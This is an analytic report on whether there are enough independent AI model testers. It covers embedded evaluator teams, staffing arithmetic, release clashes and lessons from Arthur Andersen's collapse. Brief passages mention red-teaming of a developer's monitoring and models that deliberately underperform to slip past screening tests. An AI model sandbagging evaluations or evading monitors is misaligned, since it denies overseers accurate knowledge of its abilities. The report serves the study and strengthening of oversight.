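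The share of Apollo's staff involved is harder to work out because there is no public headcount. Six people would be a fifth of an organisation of 30 but a tenth of one of 60. Over four months they supply about 104 staff-weeks, equal to two people working for a year. At its advertised pace of a campaign every couple of weeks, Apollo might otherwise have run eight or nine campaigns in that time. It will lose fewer than that if other staff can run some of them.

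Unless METR and Apollo hired replacements, these teams mostly move capacity from one kind of work to another. They may still get more done per hour, because an embedded team doesn't have to negotiate access for every model and already knows the company's systems when a new model arrives. Anthropic was releasing about eight flagship models a year in 2026, so METR's team could spend an average of 36 staff-weeks on each. If Anthropic doubled its pace, the average would fall to 18, but the team could reuse much of what it had learned about training and monitoring.

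An embedded team helps only with the subjects it understands, so Anthropic still needs SecureBio or another biology tester. Embedding also doesn't help companies without a team. A smaller developer that hoped to hire METR for a release test may now find that the evaluator it needs is working at Anthropic until spring.

### What the wall inside METR costs

METR can't let its staff at Anthropic tell colleagues on an OpenAI project what they have seen. Its existing rules for unreleased models suggest how it could keep that information separate. METR (2026) limits who can see a model's outputs and makes a secret copy of its analysis code for each evaluation. If the team at Anthropic improves its copy, somebody has to remove confidential details before the rest of METR can use the improvement. Colleagues outside the team also can't check its unredacted evidence, so at least one of the six has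 to review the others' work.

The biggest reason for needing extra evaluators may be that they can't move between companies as the workload shifts. In this invented example, two companies each need nine evaluators around a major launch and three at other times, and they launch in different months.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month of an Anthropic launch | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Month of an OpenAI launch | 3 | 9 | 12 |
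| Staff needed if people can move | – | – | 12 |
| Staff needed with a wall | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The wall raises the number of people needed by half. If both companies launched in the same month, METR would need 18 people with or without the wall.

METR can't remove the information barrier, since few companies would admit an evaluator who might pass on what it learned to a rival. Testers could need fewer people if they specialised, with METR at one company and Apollo at another, but this would make it harder to compare companies. METR's Frontier Risk Report was valuable partly because the same group examined four companies.

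### What $2 billion could buy

Accenture could increase the supply of outside evaluators more than any nonprofit. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money will build capacity "in this area", meaning independent evaluation. Accenture, in its own announcement, describes the money more broadly as investment in AI safety, which could include products and research unrelated to evaluating Anthropic.

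Two billion dollars would come to $400 million a year. If all of it went to evaluators, it would pay for 800 people, assuming each costs $500,000 a year, including computing and offices. The real number will almost certainly be far lower, and neither company has given the team's size.

The evaluators would come first from Faculty, the AI business that will lead the work. Faculty had about 400 staff when Accenture agreed to buy it in January, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). It has tested models for some leading AI companies, but much of its work has been building systems for governments, hospitals and other clients. If one in ten of its staff could evaluate a frontier model, that would be about 40 people, more than METR's technical staff. Moving them from client projects would add to testing capacity, and because the partnership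 isn't exclusive, they could also work at other developers.

Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture as a whole would easily meet that standard. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even Anthropic's entire $1 billion would be about 1.4% of one year's revenue. Faculty's managers might depend on the contract much more.

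### Staffing teams at six developers

The number of people needed at the six companies that signed the Accord depends on whether they copy Anthropic or OpenAI. The table assumes that all four of OpenAI's partners have teams the size of Apollo's, which is a guess. It counts people who work on this all year.

| Pattern at each company | People per company | People for six companies |
|---|---|---|
| One team of six, present four months a year | 2 | 12 |
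| One permanent team of six | 6 | 36 |
| Four teams of six, present four months a year | 8 | 48 |
| Four permanent teams of six | 24 | 144 |

Thirty-six people are too few if every post must always be filled. If each person works 48 weeks a year, covering holidays raises the number to 39. It rises to about 45 if evaluators also leave after two years, to keep them from growing too loyal to their hosts, and spend their last three months training a successor. Each team would also need a leader senior enough to argue with the company's researchers, and those leaders are probably harder to find than the other five members.

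A pool of 12 people could visit all six companies in turn, but each company would have no embedded evaluators for two-thirds of the year. These gaps would make it harder to notice problems during training, which is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. Good records would help evaluators study some of what happened before they arrived. OpenAI, for example, plans to let METR sample intermediate versions of a model, along with monitoring records, from its largest training run. But the evaluators would still arrive too late to warn the company during the run.

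## Are there enough testers for every frontier release?

Over a full year, there are probably enough outside testers to give every flagship release four weeks of testing in four risk areas. There may not be enough to do that and also keep a permanent team inside each of six AI companies. But few releases now get close to four weeks, so the number of testers can't be the only reason testing is so limited.

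The estimate below compares demand with supply, both in staff-weeks per year:

Demand = releases × risk areas × staff-weeks per evaluation + embedded teams + audits

Supply = qualified staff × share of their time spent on testing × 48 working weeks

### Demand and supply in three cases

| Demand | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases per year | 15 | 21 | 24 |
| Risk areas | 3 | 4 | 5 |
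| Staff-weeks per evaluation | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| **Testing releases** | 135 | 672 | 2,400 |
| **Embedded teams** | 392 | 1,728 | 2,304 |
| **Audits** | 40 | 64 | 80 |
| **Total** | 567 | 2,464 | 4,784 |

The low case counts only models that set a record on Epoch AI's index. The middle case counts the flagship models that seven companies released in 2025, and the high case adjusts that count for OpenAI and Anthropic's faster pace of releases in 2026.

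The three risk areas are biology, hacking and autonomy. Deception is the fourth, and OpenAI says outsiders tested GPT-5 in all four. The high case adds manipulation, which the EU's Code of Practice makes compulsory.

The labour per evaluation is the least reliable of these numbers, because testers rarely publish it. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring, which gives the figure of three staff-weeks. The other two figures assume two or five people working for 20 business days, the period the Code gives as an example.

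For embedded teams, the low case includes only METR's six people at Anthropic and Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI. In the middle case, each of six companies has one permanent team of six. In the high case, each company has four teams of six for a third of the year. Each audit takes one specialist eight weeks, not counting the ordinary auditors who would do most of the work.

The total leaves out company-wide studies like the one METR spent 11 weeks on at Anthropic. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described that study as separate from the embedded evaluators. One such study a year at each of six companies would add 132 to 330 staff-weeks, if two to five people worked on each. But an embedded team might test some of its host's releases itself, in which case the table counts that work twice.

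| Supply | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified staff | 95 | 165 | 275 |
| Share of time spent on testing | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| **Staff-weeks per year** | 1,140 | 3,168 | 7,920 |

Eight organisations are named as testers of at least one of the ten OpenAI and Anthropic releases examined earlier. METR has 25 technical staff. Comparable figures for the other seven are hard to find, so the three cases assume that they average 10, 20 or 30 people who could do this work. The high case adds 40 people from Faculty, Accenture's AI business.

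The share of time is also a guess. Testers do plenty of other work. For example, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had changed the value of what they produce, and Apollo Research has separate teams for monitoring and governance.

In the middle case, supply exceeds demand by 704 staff-weeks, or about 15 people working all year. But the high estimate of supply is 14 times the low estimate of demand, and the low estimate of supply is only 24% of the high estimate of demand. That range is too wide to tell whether there are enough testers for every frontier release.

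The comparison is more informative for release tests alone, which take 672 staff-weeks in the middle case. Even the low supply estimate leaves 748 staff-weeks after subtracting the time used by the two existing embedded teams. Yet named outsiders ran biology tests on fewer than half of the ten releases and hacking tests on only half.

### The assumption that matters most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one assumption at a time, from its low value to its high one.

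| Assumption | Range | Surplus or shortfall (staff-weeks) | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified staff | 95 to 275 | −640 to +2,816 | 3,456 |
| Share of time spent on testing | 25% to 60% | −484 to +2,288 | 2,772 |
| Embedded teams | 392 to 2,304 staff-weeks | +2,040 to +128 | 1,912 |
| Staff-weeks per evaluation | 3 to 20 | +1,124 to −304 | 1,428 |
| Risk areas | 3 to 5 | +872 to +536 | 336 |
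| Releases per year | 15 to 24 | +896 to +608 | 288 |
| Audits | 40 to 80 staff-weeks | +728 to +688 | 40 |

The number of qualified staff affects the estimate most, 12 times as much as the number of releases. This is partly because the range for staff is so wide, since the organisations disclose so little. Publishing how many people run tests at all eight organisations, and for how much of the year, would improve the estimate far more than agreeing on what counts as a frontier model.

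### Biology and hacking on their own

The total doesn't distinguish between testers with different skills. Splitting it by specialism requires even rougher guesses about staff, but shows where a shortage is more likely.

| | Biology: low | Middle | High | Hacking: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing releases | 45 | 168 | 480 | 45 | 168 | 480 |
| Laboratory trials | 0 | 200 | 400 | – | – | – |
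| Building test networks | – | – | – | 48 | 96 | 192 |
| **Demand** | 45 | 368 | 880 | 93 | 264 | 672 |
| Qualified staff | 8 | 16 | 32 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| **Supply** | 96 | 307 | 922 | 180 | 576 | 1,728 |

The low figure for biology staff is eight, counting the four people who ran the 2026 laboratory trial and the four at SecureBio whom they thanked for help. The other staff figures are guesses, and the shares of time are the same as before. A laboratory trial takes about 200 staff-weeks, and the middle case assumes one trial a year and the high case two. For hacking, the low, middle and high cases assume that one, two and four people spend the whole year building simulated networks for models to attack.

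In the middle case, biology testing is 61 staff-weeks short, while hacking has 312 to spare. Without the trial, the same biology testers could test all 21 releases and have 139 staff-weeks left. Whether there are enough of them therefore depends on whether written tests are still enough.

Testing for hacking could still run short of something other than people, such as unpublished software flaws to build tests from. A serious incident could also quickly use up testers' spare time.

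### When two models arrive at once

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. METR published no evaluation report on either, though Wikipedia's *METR* article lists METR measurements for both.

METR's evaluation reports have also been unevenly spaced. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six in the 11 weeks between 31 January and 16 April 2025, and only three in the rest of the year. Two of the six were on DeepSeek models, which METR tested without the company's involvement, so it had no company deadline to meet. The other four involved OpenAI, Anthropic or both.

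Suppose a team needs one working week to test a model. Two companies both offer it access on the same Monday and plan to release their models the following Monday. No other model arrives for the five weeks after that. The team can't test both models properly before release, so it has to skip one, spend two and a half days on each, or test one after its release. Yet over the full six weeks, it has time to test six models, three times as many as arrive.

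Longer testing windows make such clashes more common. With 21 releases a year and four weeks of testing for each, an average of *a* = 21/52 × 4, or about 1.6, models are under test at any time. Telephone engineers have a formula, which they owe to the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang, for the share of calls that find every line busy. With testing teams instead of telephone lines, the share of releases that *n* teams miss is

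(*a*ⁿ/*n*!) / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ⁿ/*n*!)

| Teams in one risk area | Releases missed, one-week windows | Releases missed, four-week windows | Time each team is busy, four-week windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 5% | 33% | 54% |
| 3 | under 1% | 15% | 46% |
| 4 | under 1% | 6% | 38% |

With four-week windows, two teams have more than enough time over the year but still miss a third of the releases. Covering 94% takes four teams, and each spends less than half its time on release tests.

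In the middle case for biology, 16 people spend 40% of their time on testing, which equals about six full-time staff, or three teams of two. These teams would miss about 15% of releases. If a laboratory trial occupied four of the six staff for a year, the one remaining team would miss 62%.

The formula assumes that release dates are random and that a busy team never comes back to a model it missed. If companies time their launches to answer a rival's, the clashes will be worse than the formula predicts. Testers can miss fewer models by preparing before they get access, and by doing research, audits and company-wide studies in the quiet weeks. Filling the quiet weeks helps only if testers can pause that work at short notice, and METR can't pull its people out of Anthropic whenever another company has a launch.

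### Too few people or too little access?

The obvious explanation for thin coverage is a lack of qualified people, and METR's trouble with hiring supports it.

Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan has a different explanation. He told Axios that short testing windows, limited connections to the models and expensive benchmarks all feel "downstream" of companies giving access voluntarily. A tester who depends on a company's goodwill can't insist on a month with the model or hold up the launch until the work is done. A second tester would face the same deadline and might have to share the same connection. On this view, hiring more testers would change little until testers had a right to test.

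The argument is strong for time and connections but weaker for benchmarks. The price of an unpublished software flaw depends on who else wants to buy it, and a law guaranteeing access to models wouldn't lower that price.

Companies' control over who tests their models and what testers can publish also fits Chan's explanation. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as talks went on. The companies also choose their reviewers, so a qualified tester whom no company invites adds nothing to pre-release coverage.

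Several observations could separate the two explanations:

| Situation | If there are too few people | If there is too little access |
|---|---|---|
| A company offers a tester 20 business days | The tester declines or asks to start later | The tester accepts and goes deeper |
| A model's weights are public | Few testers examine it | Coverage is much better than for closed models |
| Another qualified tester enters the field | More releases get a test | The same releases get the same few days |
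| Nobody is about to launch a model | Testers are still behind with earlier work | Testers are waiting for the next invitation |

The evidence so far is mixed on whether a shortage of staff or a lack of access limits outside testing. When Anthropic offered METR an employee's access, METR found six people to use it, so a lack of access had been limiting at least that kind of work. SecureBio agreed to five days with GPT-6 Astra and got four, a shortfall that hiring more people would not have fixed. But anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, and METR has published no report on a Chinese one since June 2025. That suggests a lack of staff, or a decision that other work mattered more.

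UK AISI attributed the limited depth of its work on Astra to "limited testing time", which could mean that OpenAI gave the institute too few days or that the institute's staff were busy.

Testers could resolve much of this by publishing a short log for each release that records when the developer offered access, whether they accepted, how many people they assigned, and why they dropped any planned tests. A developer could also give two similar testers the same model, one for a week and the other for four weeks. If the tester with four weeks found little more, the length of access would matter less than testers say.

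Short testing windows may also hide a shortage of testers by limiting how much work they can do on each release. Two people with a model for one week can put in only two staff-weeks, while the middle case assumes eight. Across 21 releases and four risk areas, that comes to 168 staff-weeks a year instead of 672. If a law gave every tester four weeks, release tests would require four times as much staff time, and two biology teams that had missed 5% of releases would miss 33%.

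Chan is probably right that more testers alone would not help much today, but his remedy would make the number of testers matter more. A government that required testing without adding testers could end up with longer tests of fewer models.

### Will money and new entrants close the gap?

Kevin Werbach, who directs the Wharton Accountable AI Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the sector is "not robust enough right now". Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", referring to METR's team at Anthropic. He wants the number of embedded evaluators to grow as models become more capable. Brundage and colleagues call for "rapid growth in auditor capacity" but warn that it must not come at the expense of quality.

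Andrew Freedman of the policy nonprofit Fathom is more hopeful. He told CNBC that he has never seen an issue move so fast in 20 years of politics and policy work, and that he expects an "influx of capital". Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would have the government license private testers, so he is also trying to bring that influx about.

New organisations are appearing. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The institute promotes audits of companies, so it may do more for auditing than for testing models for pathogen or hacking risks.

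The cost looks manageable. If qualified staff spend 40% of their time on this testing, it would take about 250 of them to meet the high estimate of demand, 85 more than in the middle case. Those additional 85 would cost $42.5 million a year, at $500,000 each including computing and offices. Donors committed $71 million to METR alone in six months, although METR may receive it over several years.

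The money has not yet led to many more testers. The $71 million is about 14 times what METR thought each of its main lines of work could use in 2026, but METR still has fewer than 50 staff. This suggests that hiring lags well behind fundraising, though it is weak evidence against Freedman because some of the commitments are only months old.

An influx of capital can also reduce the number of outside testers. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. A smaller organisation might accept, and the developer would then own one of its former outside assessors.

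The fastest way to get more testing could be for existing testers to spend more of their time on it. If the 165 people in the middle case spent 60% of their time on testing instead of 40%, they would supply 4,752 staff-weeks, almost enough to meet the high estimate of demand. But they would have to give up a third of their other work. At Apollo, that other work includes research into how scheming arises, which Apollo ranks above evaluations.

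## What happened to audit capacity after Arthur Andersen collapsed?

When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, about 2,400 public companies in the United States needed a new auditor. Most found one within about six months, partly because rival firms took over many of Andersen's offices. Audit fees then rose steeply, mainly because a new law added work to each audit. The loss of a major AI tester would probably be harder to recover from, because some risk areas have no rival to take over the work and a developer can usually release a model without an outside test.

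### From eight large firms to four

US law requires public companies to have an independent auditor check their financial statements. In the mid-1980s, eight firms audited most large companies. *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study Congress ordered from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) after Andersen's collapse, explains why they merged. Their clients were expanding abroad and wanted auditors with offices in the same countries. New computer systems were expensive, and accounting firms, as partnerships, couldn't sell shares to pay for them. Merging was also the fastest way to gain experts in a particular industry.

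| Year | Event | Large firms left |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Ernst & Whinney merges with Arthur Young; Deloitte Haskins & Sells merges with Touche Ross | 6 |
| 1998 | Price Waterhouse merges with Coopers & Lybrand | 5 |
| 2002 | Arthur Andersen collapses | 4 |

The survivors were Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), known as the Big Four.

Before its collapse, Andersen had revenue of more than $9 billion and about 85,000 staff worldwide, roughly 28,000 of them in the United States. One of its clients was Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits. Andersen's staff had destroyed documents about Enron, and in March 2002 a federal grand jury indicted the firm itself for obstruction of justice. A trial jury convicted it that June. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury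 instructions had been too vague, but by then Andersen no longer had an audit business.

### How rivals took over the work

Andersen's clients had good reason to leave before the verdict, because a convicted firm can't audit public companies. GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, bars convicted felons from practising before it.

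*Competition for Andersen's Clients* (Kohlbeck, Mayhew and colleagues, 2008) counted fewer than 20 clients leaving Andersen in January and February 2002 combined. Departures rose to between 20 and 40 a week in March and peaked at 80 in the week after the trial began. These figures may be too low, because Accountancy Age's *One-in-ten audit clients have left Andersen* reported 62 departures in a single week early on. By 1 July only about 100 public clients remained, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies on 31 August.

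GAO traced 1,085 of Andersen's former public clients, fewer than half of the total. The Big Four took on 938 of them, and the other 147 went to 52 smaller firms. All but one of the 86 clients with more than $5 billion in assets chose a Big Four firm, compared with 71% of those with less than $100 million. These shares may be different for Andersen's public clients as a whole.

Deloitte, EY and the smaller firm BDO Seidman each discussed buying Andersen's whole US audit practice, but the press reported that buyers feared taking on its liability for Enron. Andersen then sold the practice in pieces, starting with its Silicon Valley office in April. Kohlbeck and colleagues used news reports to identify 65 offices that had served public clients, and found that Big Four firms had effectively bought 39 of them.

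Firms that bought Andersen offices kept 70% of those offices' clients. Where nobody bought the office, even EY, the most successful of the Big Four at winning clients, gained only 26%. Firms were more likely to buy an office if they had already won some of its clients, which suggests that they may have wanted its staff to help with the extra work. PwC bought no offices, partly because it worried about Andersen's legal problems.

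Clients valued the auditors who already knew their accounts. *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change* (Blouin, Grein and Rountree, 2007) describes how Casella Waste Systems hired KPMG in May 2002 because it expected its Andersen team in Boston to move there. The Boston office went to PwC instead, so Casella dropped KPMG within a month and hired PwC. (Kohlbeck and colleagues record no purchases by PwC, so the two studies evidently classify some moves differently.) In a GAO survey of large companies, half of the 34 former Andersen clients had followed the partner in charge of their audit to a new firm.

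Kohlbeck and colleagues could not track individual employees, so this evidence doesn't show how many of Andersen's auditors stayed in the profession. The number of large firms fell by a fifth, but if most of those auditors moved with their clients, the number of working auditors fell by much less.

The SEC also gave clients more time, by extending their deadlines for filing audited accounts and setting up telephone lines for questions.

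### More work for four firms

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom had collapsed. The Act required auditors to report on a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. Companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares had to comply for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004. The Act also barred auditors from selling some other services, such as bookkeeping, to the companies they audited.

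Fees had already started rising before the internal-control audits began. One source that GAO cites put the average increase for companies in the S&P 500 share index at 27% in 2002. GAO later compared fees with the size of the companies that paid them:

| Company's yearly revenue | Rise in median fee as a share of assets, 2000 to 2006 | Median fee after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 334% | $111,000 |
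| $100 million to $1 billion | 239% | $900,000 |
| Over $1 billion | 190% | $3,156,000 |

To separate the causes, GAO built a statistical model using data on more than 12,000 companies from 2000 to 2006. After allowing for other differences, GAO found that companies that had an internal-control audit, which required extra work, paid about 45% more in audit fees than those that didn't. Large companies in industries where the audit market was 10% more concentrated than average, and competition therefore weaker, paid only about 0.5% more.

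This is good evidence that extra work was a major cause of the increase, but it doesn't show that losing Andersen was harmless. The model compared industries after controlling for changes that affected all companies in a given year, so it could not reveal a nationwide price rise after five firms became four.

Kohlbeck and colleagues looked more directly at what Andersen's clients paid. Those with less than $1 billion in assets generally got a discount if they switched on the open market, where several auditors could bid. Larger clients, which had fewer firms to choose from, generally didn't. Clients paid a premium if they left the firm that had bought their Andersen office. Having one fewer audit firm therefore probably cost some companies money, though much less than the new audits did.

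The Big Four responded partly by hiring. Their US professional staff, including partners, grew 24%, from about 71,000 in 2002 to 88,000 in 2006, according to figures in GAO's two reports. These totals include tax and consulting staff, so the number of auditors may have grown at a different rate. One of the four firms told GAO that it had more than doubled its number of technical experts between 2003 and 2007.

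The Big Four also dropped some small clients. They audited 44% of public companies with revenue below $100 million in 2002 and 22% in 2006. Firm officials and others told GAO that a shortage of resources had led the largest firms to resign from some small audits or raise their fees beyond what the companies would pay. Smaller auditors took over much of this work, which made the market for auditing small companies less concentrated.

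They could not do the same for the largest companies. In 2006 the next four firms combined had over 2,600 fewer professional staff, excluding partners, than KPMG, the smallest of the Big Four. More than 70% of midsize and smaller firms in GAO's survey weren't trying to win large public companies as clients. Among those that wanted such work, 58% called difficulty recruiting and keeping qualified staff a great or very great obstacle.

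It is harder to tell whether audits got better or worse. Most people who discussed quality with GAO thought it had improved, and some credited the Act, but four, including academics and a former regulatory official, worried about the effect of having so few firms. Blouin and colleagues tried to measure reporting quality at 407 former Andersen clients by looking for unusually large accounting adjustments, which managers can use to make profits look better. Companies with large adjustments that chose an entirely new auditor still had large adjustments a year later, while similar companies that followed their Andersen team to a new firm reduced theirs. One year is a short follow-up, but the result gives no reason to assume that a new auditor is stricter.

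The Act also changed who checked the auditors. Until then, the profession had largely regulated itself through its own association. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit supervised by the SEC, to register audit firms, set standards, inspect their work and discipline them. Each year the board inspects firms with more than 100 public clients, and it inspects others at least every three years. It began with limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003 and started full inspections in 2004. The board therefore needed about two years to get fully started, even in a profession with established standards, and a similar board for AI auditors could face the same delay.

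### Why prosecutors spared KPMG

In August 2005, KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters that helped wealthy clients avoid billions of dollars in tax. The Justice Department charged the firm but agreed to drop the charge if KPMG paid $456 million, accepted an outside monitor and gave up part of its tax business. KPMG continued auditing. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said that convicting an organisation could hurt innocent workers and even the national economy.

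A conviction would almost certainly have left three large firms. To estimate the effect of losing one, GAO used the sum of squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000. In 2006 the audit market scored 2,300, the equivalent of about 4.3 firms of equal size. If the smallest of the Big Four had failed and its clients had dispersed as Andersen's did, the score would have risen to about 3,000, or 3.3 equal firms. (Autonomy testing, with METR as its only named tester, would score 10,000.)

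Large companies would have had even less choice than these averages suggest. In GAO's survey, 86% of them were unlikely to hire a midsize auditor, and 96% bought some other service from a Big Four firm, which could rule that firm out as their auditor. A company that used one Big Four firm for its audit and another for bookkeeping would have had two alternatives, and only one if KPMG had failed.

Regulators have been less hesitant with small firms. In May 2024 the SEC accused BF Borgers, a Colorado audit firm, of fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and permanently stop auditing public companies, so its clients had to find new auditors. This disrupted them, but most were small companies that could choose from many other firms.

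Britain tried to make its largest audit firms easier to replace. In 2019 its Competition and Markets Authority found that the Big Four audited 97% of the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. It proposed that most of these companies appoint two auditors, at least one from outside the Big Four, to share responsibility for the result. The smaller firm would gain experience of large audits without having to do one alone. The government later preferred a looser version, in which a smaller firm would audit a meaningful share of a company's subsidiaries. Neither proposal had become law by the end of 2025. Shared audits need staff from two firms, so they may strain capacity at first before increasing it later.

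The Big Four still audit nearly all of the largest companies in Britain and the United States. They now face a different shortage, this time of accountants, because the number of Americans finishing accounting degrees fell for several years from the mid-2010s. Several US states have responded by letting people qualify with more work experience instead of a fifth year of study. That should bring in new accountants, but it can't quickly replace experienced ones.

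### How far the comparison with AI testing holds

Andersen's staff could go to rivals that did the same work, so an auditor who moved to KPMG was still an outside auditor. If METR closed, its autonomy testers would have no rival of similar experience to join, and any who went to AI developers would be lost to outside testing. But because METR is small, Apollo Research or a government institute could in principle hire all 25 of its technical staff, which would be far simpler than buying 39 offices.

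A replacement auditor also knew what to check and how to report it, because Andersen and its rivals followed the same accounting and auditing rules. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues call the standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors "nascent", and note that access usually depends on individually negotiated contracts. A replacement for METR would have to negotiate its own access and perhaps build its own tests, and readers could not easily compare its results with METR's.

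Changing auditors was expensive even though auditors shared common standards. Blouin and colleagues cite a GAO estimate that replacing an auditor raises first-year costs by at least 17% of the audit fee. The proportion is probably higher in AI testing because a new testing team has more to build than a new auditor does.

The timing of audits helped too, because a company whose financial year ended in December didn't need its next annual audit until early 2003. That gave a new auditor months to learn its business. AI releases don't follow a fixed yearly schedule, and testers often get only days. The SEC could also extend the legal deadlines for audits, but an American regulator has no deadline for AI tests to extend. The yearly audits in Illinois will be more like financial audits in this respect and should be easier to reassign.

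Perhaps the most important difference is that a public company can't go without an audit. Andersen's clients had to find replacements and pay what they charged, and the higher fees gave the remaining firms money and a reason to hire. An AI developer that can't find a tester can usually release its model anyway, even under the EU's Code of Practice. A shortage of AI testers may therefore lead to missing tests instead of higher prices, which would give new testers less reason to enter the market.

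When the Big Four ran short of staff, they kept their largest clients and let smaller ones go, and hundreds of smaller auditors were there to take them. If AI testers run short of staff, they may likewise concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic, but there is no comparable second tier of testers to examine models from smaller developers.

Andersen's history also weakens the idea that a firm's size keeps it independent of any one client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, argue that Andersen ignored problems at Enron to avoid upsetting a valuable client. They worry about AI assessors because many are small and could easily become dependent on one company. But Andersen was large, and the roughly $52 million Enron paid it in 2000 was less than 1% of its worldwide revenue. That money mattered much more to the Houston office that served Enron.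 The managers running Accenture's work for Anthropic could come to depend on that work in the same way.

### Would the threat of losing a licence work?

Keller Scholl objects to competing AI auditors because developers would choose whoever was fastest and cheapest. His objection depends partly on the weak penalties for bad auditing. An accountant for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000, he notes. Clients abandoned Andersen, but Scholl argues that governments have since deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business. The credit rating agencies in his comparison faced penalties only years later, and those penalties were never large enough to threaten their survival.

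Supporters of licensed verification, such as Andrew Freedman of Fathom, answer that the government would set the safety results verifiers must achieve and could revoke the licence of any that failed. Losing its licence would end a verifier's business, which is a much stronger deterrent than a fine. Verifiers would also have a reason to compete on better ways of measuring safety, because they could lose their licence for approving a dangerous model. Scholl doubts this, and thinks some customers would even see minimal checks as a sign that a developer was concentrating on useful features.

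The supporters' answer is convincing only if the government would revoke a licence. The SEC could close BF Borgers because its clients had plenty of other auditors, but the Justice Department let KPMG survive when only three other large firms remained. A government with one licensed tester for autonomy would be in a worse position than the Justice Department was, since both it and the tester would know that revoking the licence would end all licensed testing in that area.

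Having more testers would make the threat believable, but it would also give developers more chances to find a lenient one. A regulator could instead punish the people responsible and let the organisation continue. GAO considered this for accounting firms, and some of the academics and others it consulted feared that firms would have less reason to do good work. This approach would also be hard to apply to AI testers. A Big Four firm can continue after losing a partner, but a biology team with three senior specialists might not be able to finish its next evaluation if it lost one.

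## How can scarce testing capacity be stretched or increased?

Within weeks, testers could start covering more releases by examining some less closely, but each way of doing so would miss a particular kind of dangerous model. Arranging to share tools and staff takes months. Training new specialists takes longer and takes up existing specialists' time. Companies could also delay releases until a tester is free, and with three or four teams in each risk area, the average delay might be only a few days.

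### Testing some models less

Testers can save labour by testing in stages, as UK AISI has tried, and running the full evaluation only on models that score above a threshold in a short screening test. The middle case in the earlier estimate had 21 releases a year and four risk areas, or 84 evaluations of eight staff-weeks each. If screening takes one staff-week and a quarter of the models go on to the full evaluation, the total falls from 672 staff-weeks to 252.

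Screening would miss a model that deliberately underperforms, or one whose abilities appear only after more elicitation than a short test allows. If ten of the 84 evaluations would have revealed a serious danger and the screen catches 80% of those, it misses two. A threshold based on general ability would also miss a model with one unusually strong skill. It might have excluded Claude Opus 5.5, which had strong results at finding software vulnerabilities.

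Testers can also reuse an older result when a new model is similar enough, as the EU's Code of Practice allows. But this would miss the added risk when a model has hardly changed but has more dangerous tools. Brundage and colleagues note that switching on a tool, loosening a filter or changing which model answers a request can make a system much riskier. They want each result to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when one of them changes. The company would have to report such changes, and the auditor would need a way to detect any it didn't report.

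Some checks don't need repeating at every release. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine what changes slowly, such as a company's security and decision-making, once or twice a year. Each release would trigger a review of what was new, and software would monitor for changes in between. A company with five releases a year would then need one or two sets of interviews with managers instead of five.

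Governments could save more work by accepting one another's results. Chemical regulators have done this since 1981, when members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed to accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the labs followed common rules. AI testers don't yet have such detailed common rules.

They may also lack the trust. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, want the United States to set the terms for a testing body with international reach. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicts that the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan would be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards.

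The American government's own testing centre would be hard to rely on too. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the centre, recently renamed CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A European regulator can't accept results without seeing them, and might doubt them if politicians could have influenced them.

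Even if countries fully trusted each other's tests, one country's test could miss a failure in safeguards that work in English but not in Korean. Relying on a single test would also make any mistake more serious, because every country that accepted the result would repeat the mistake.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the depth of outside testing to the risk. For a model far below a danger threshold, outsiders might check only some of the developer's work. They would use their own methods on a model near or above the threshold. When they repeat tests, they would focus on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a cutoff.

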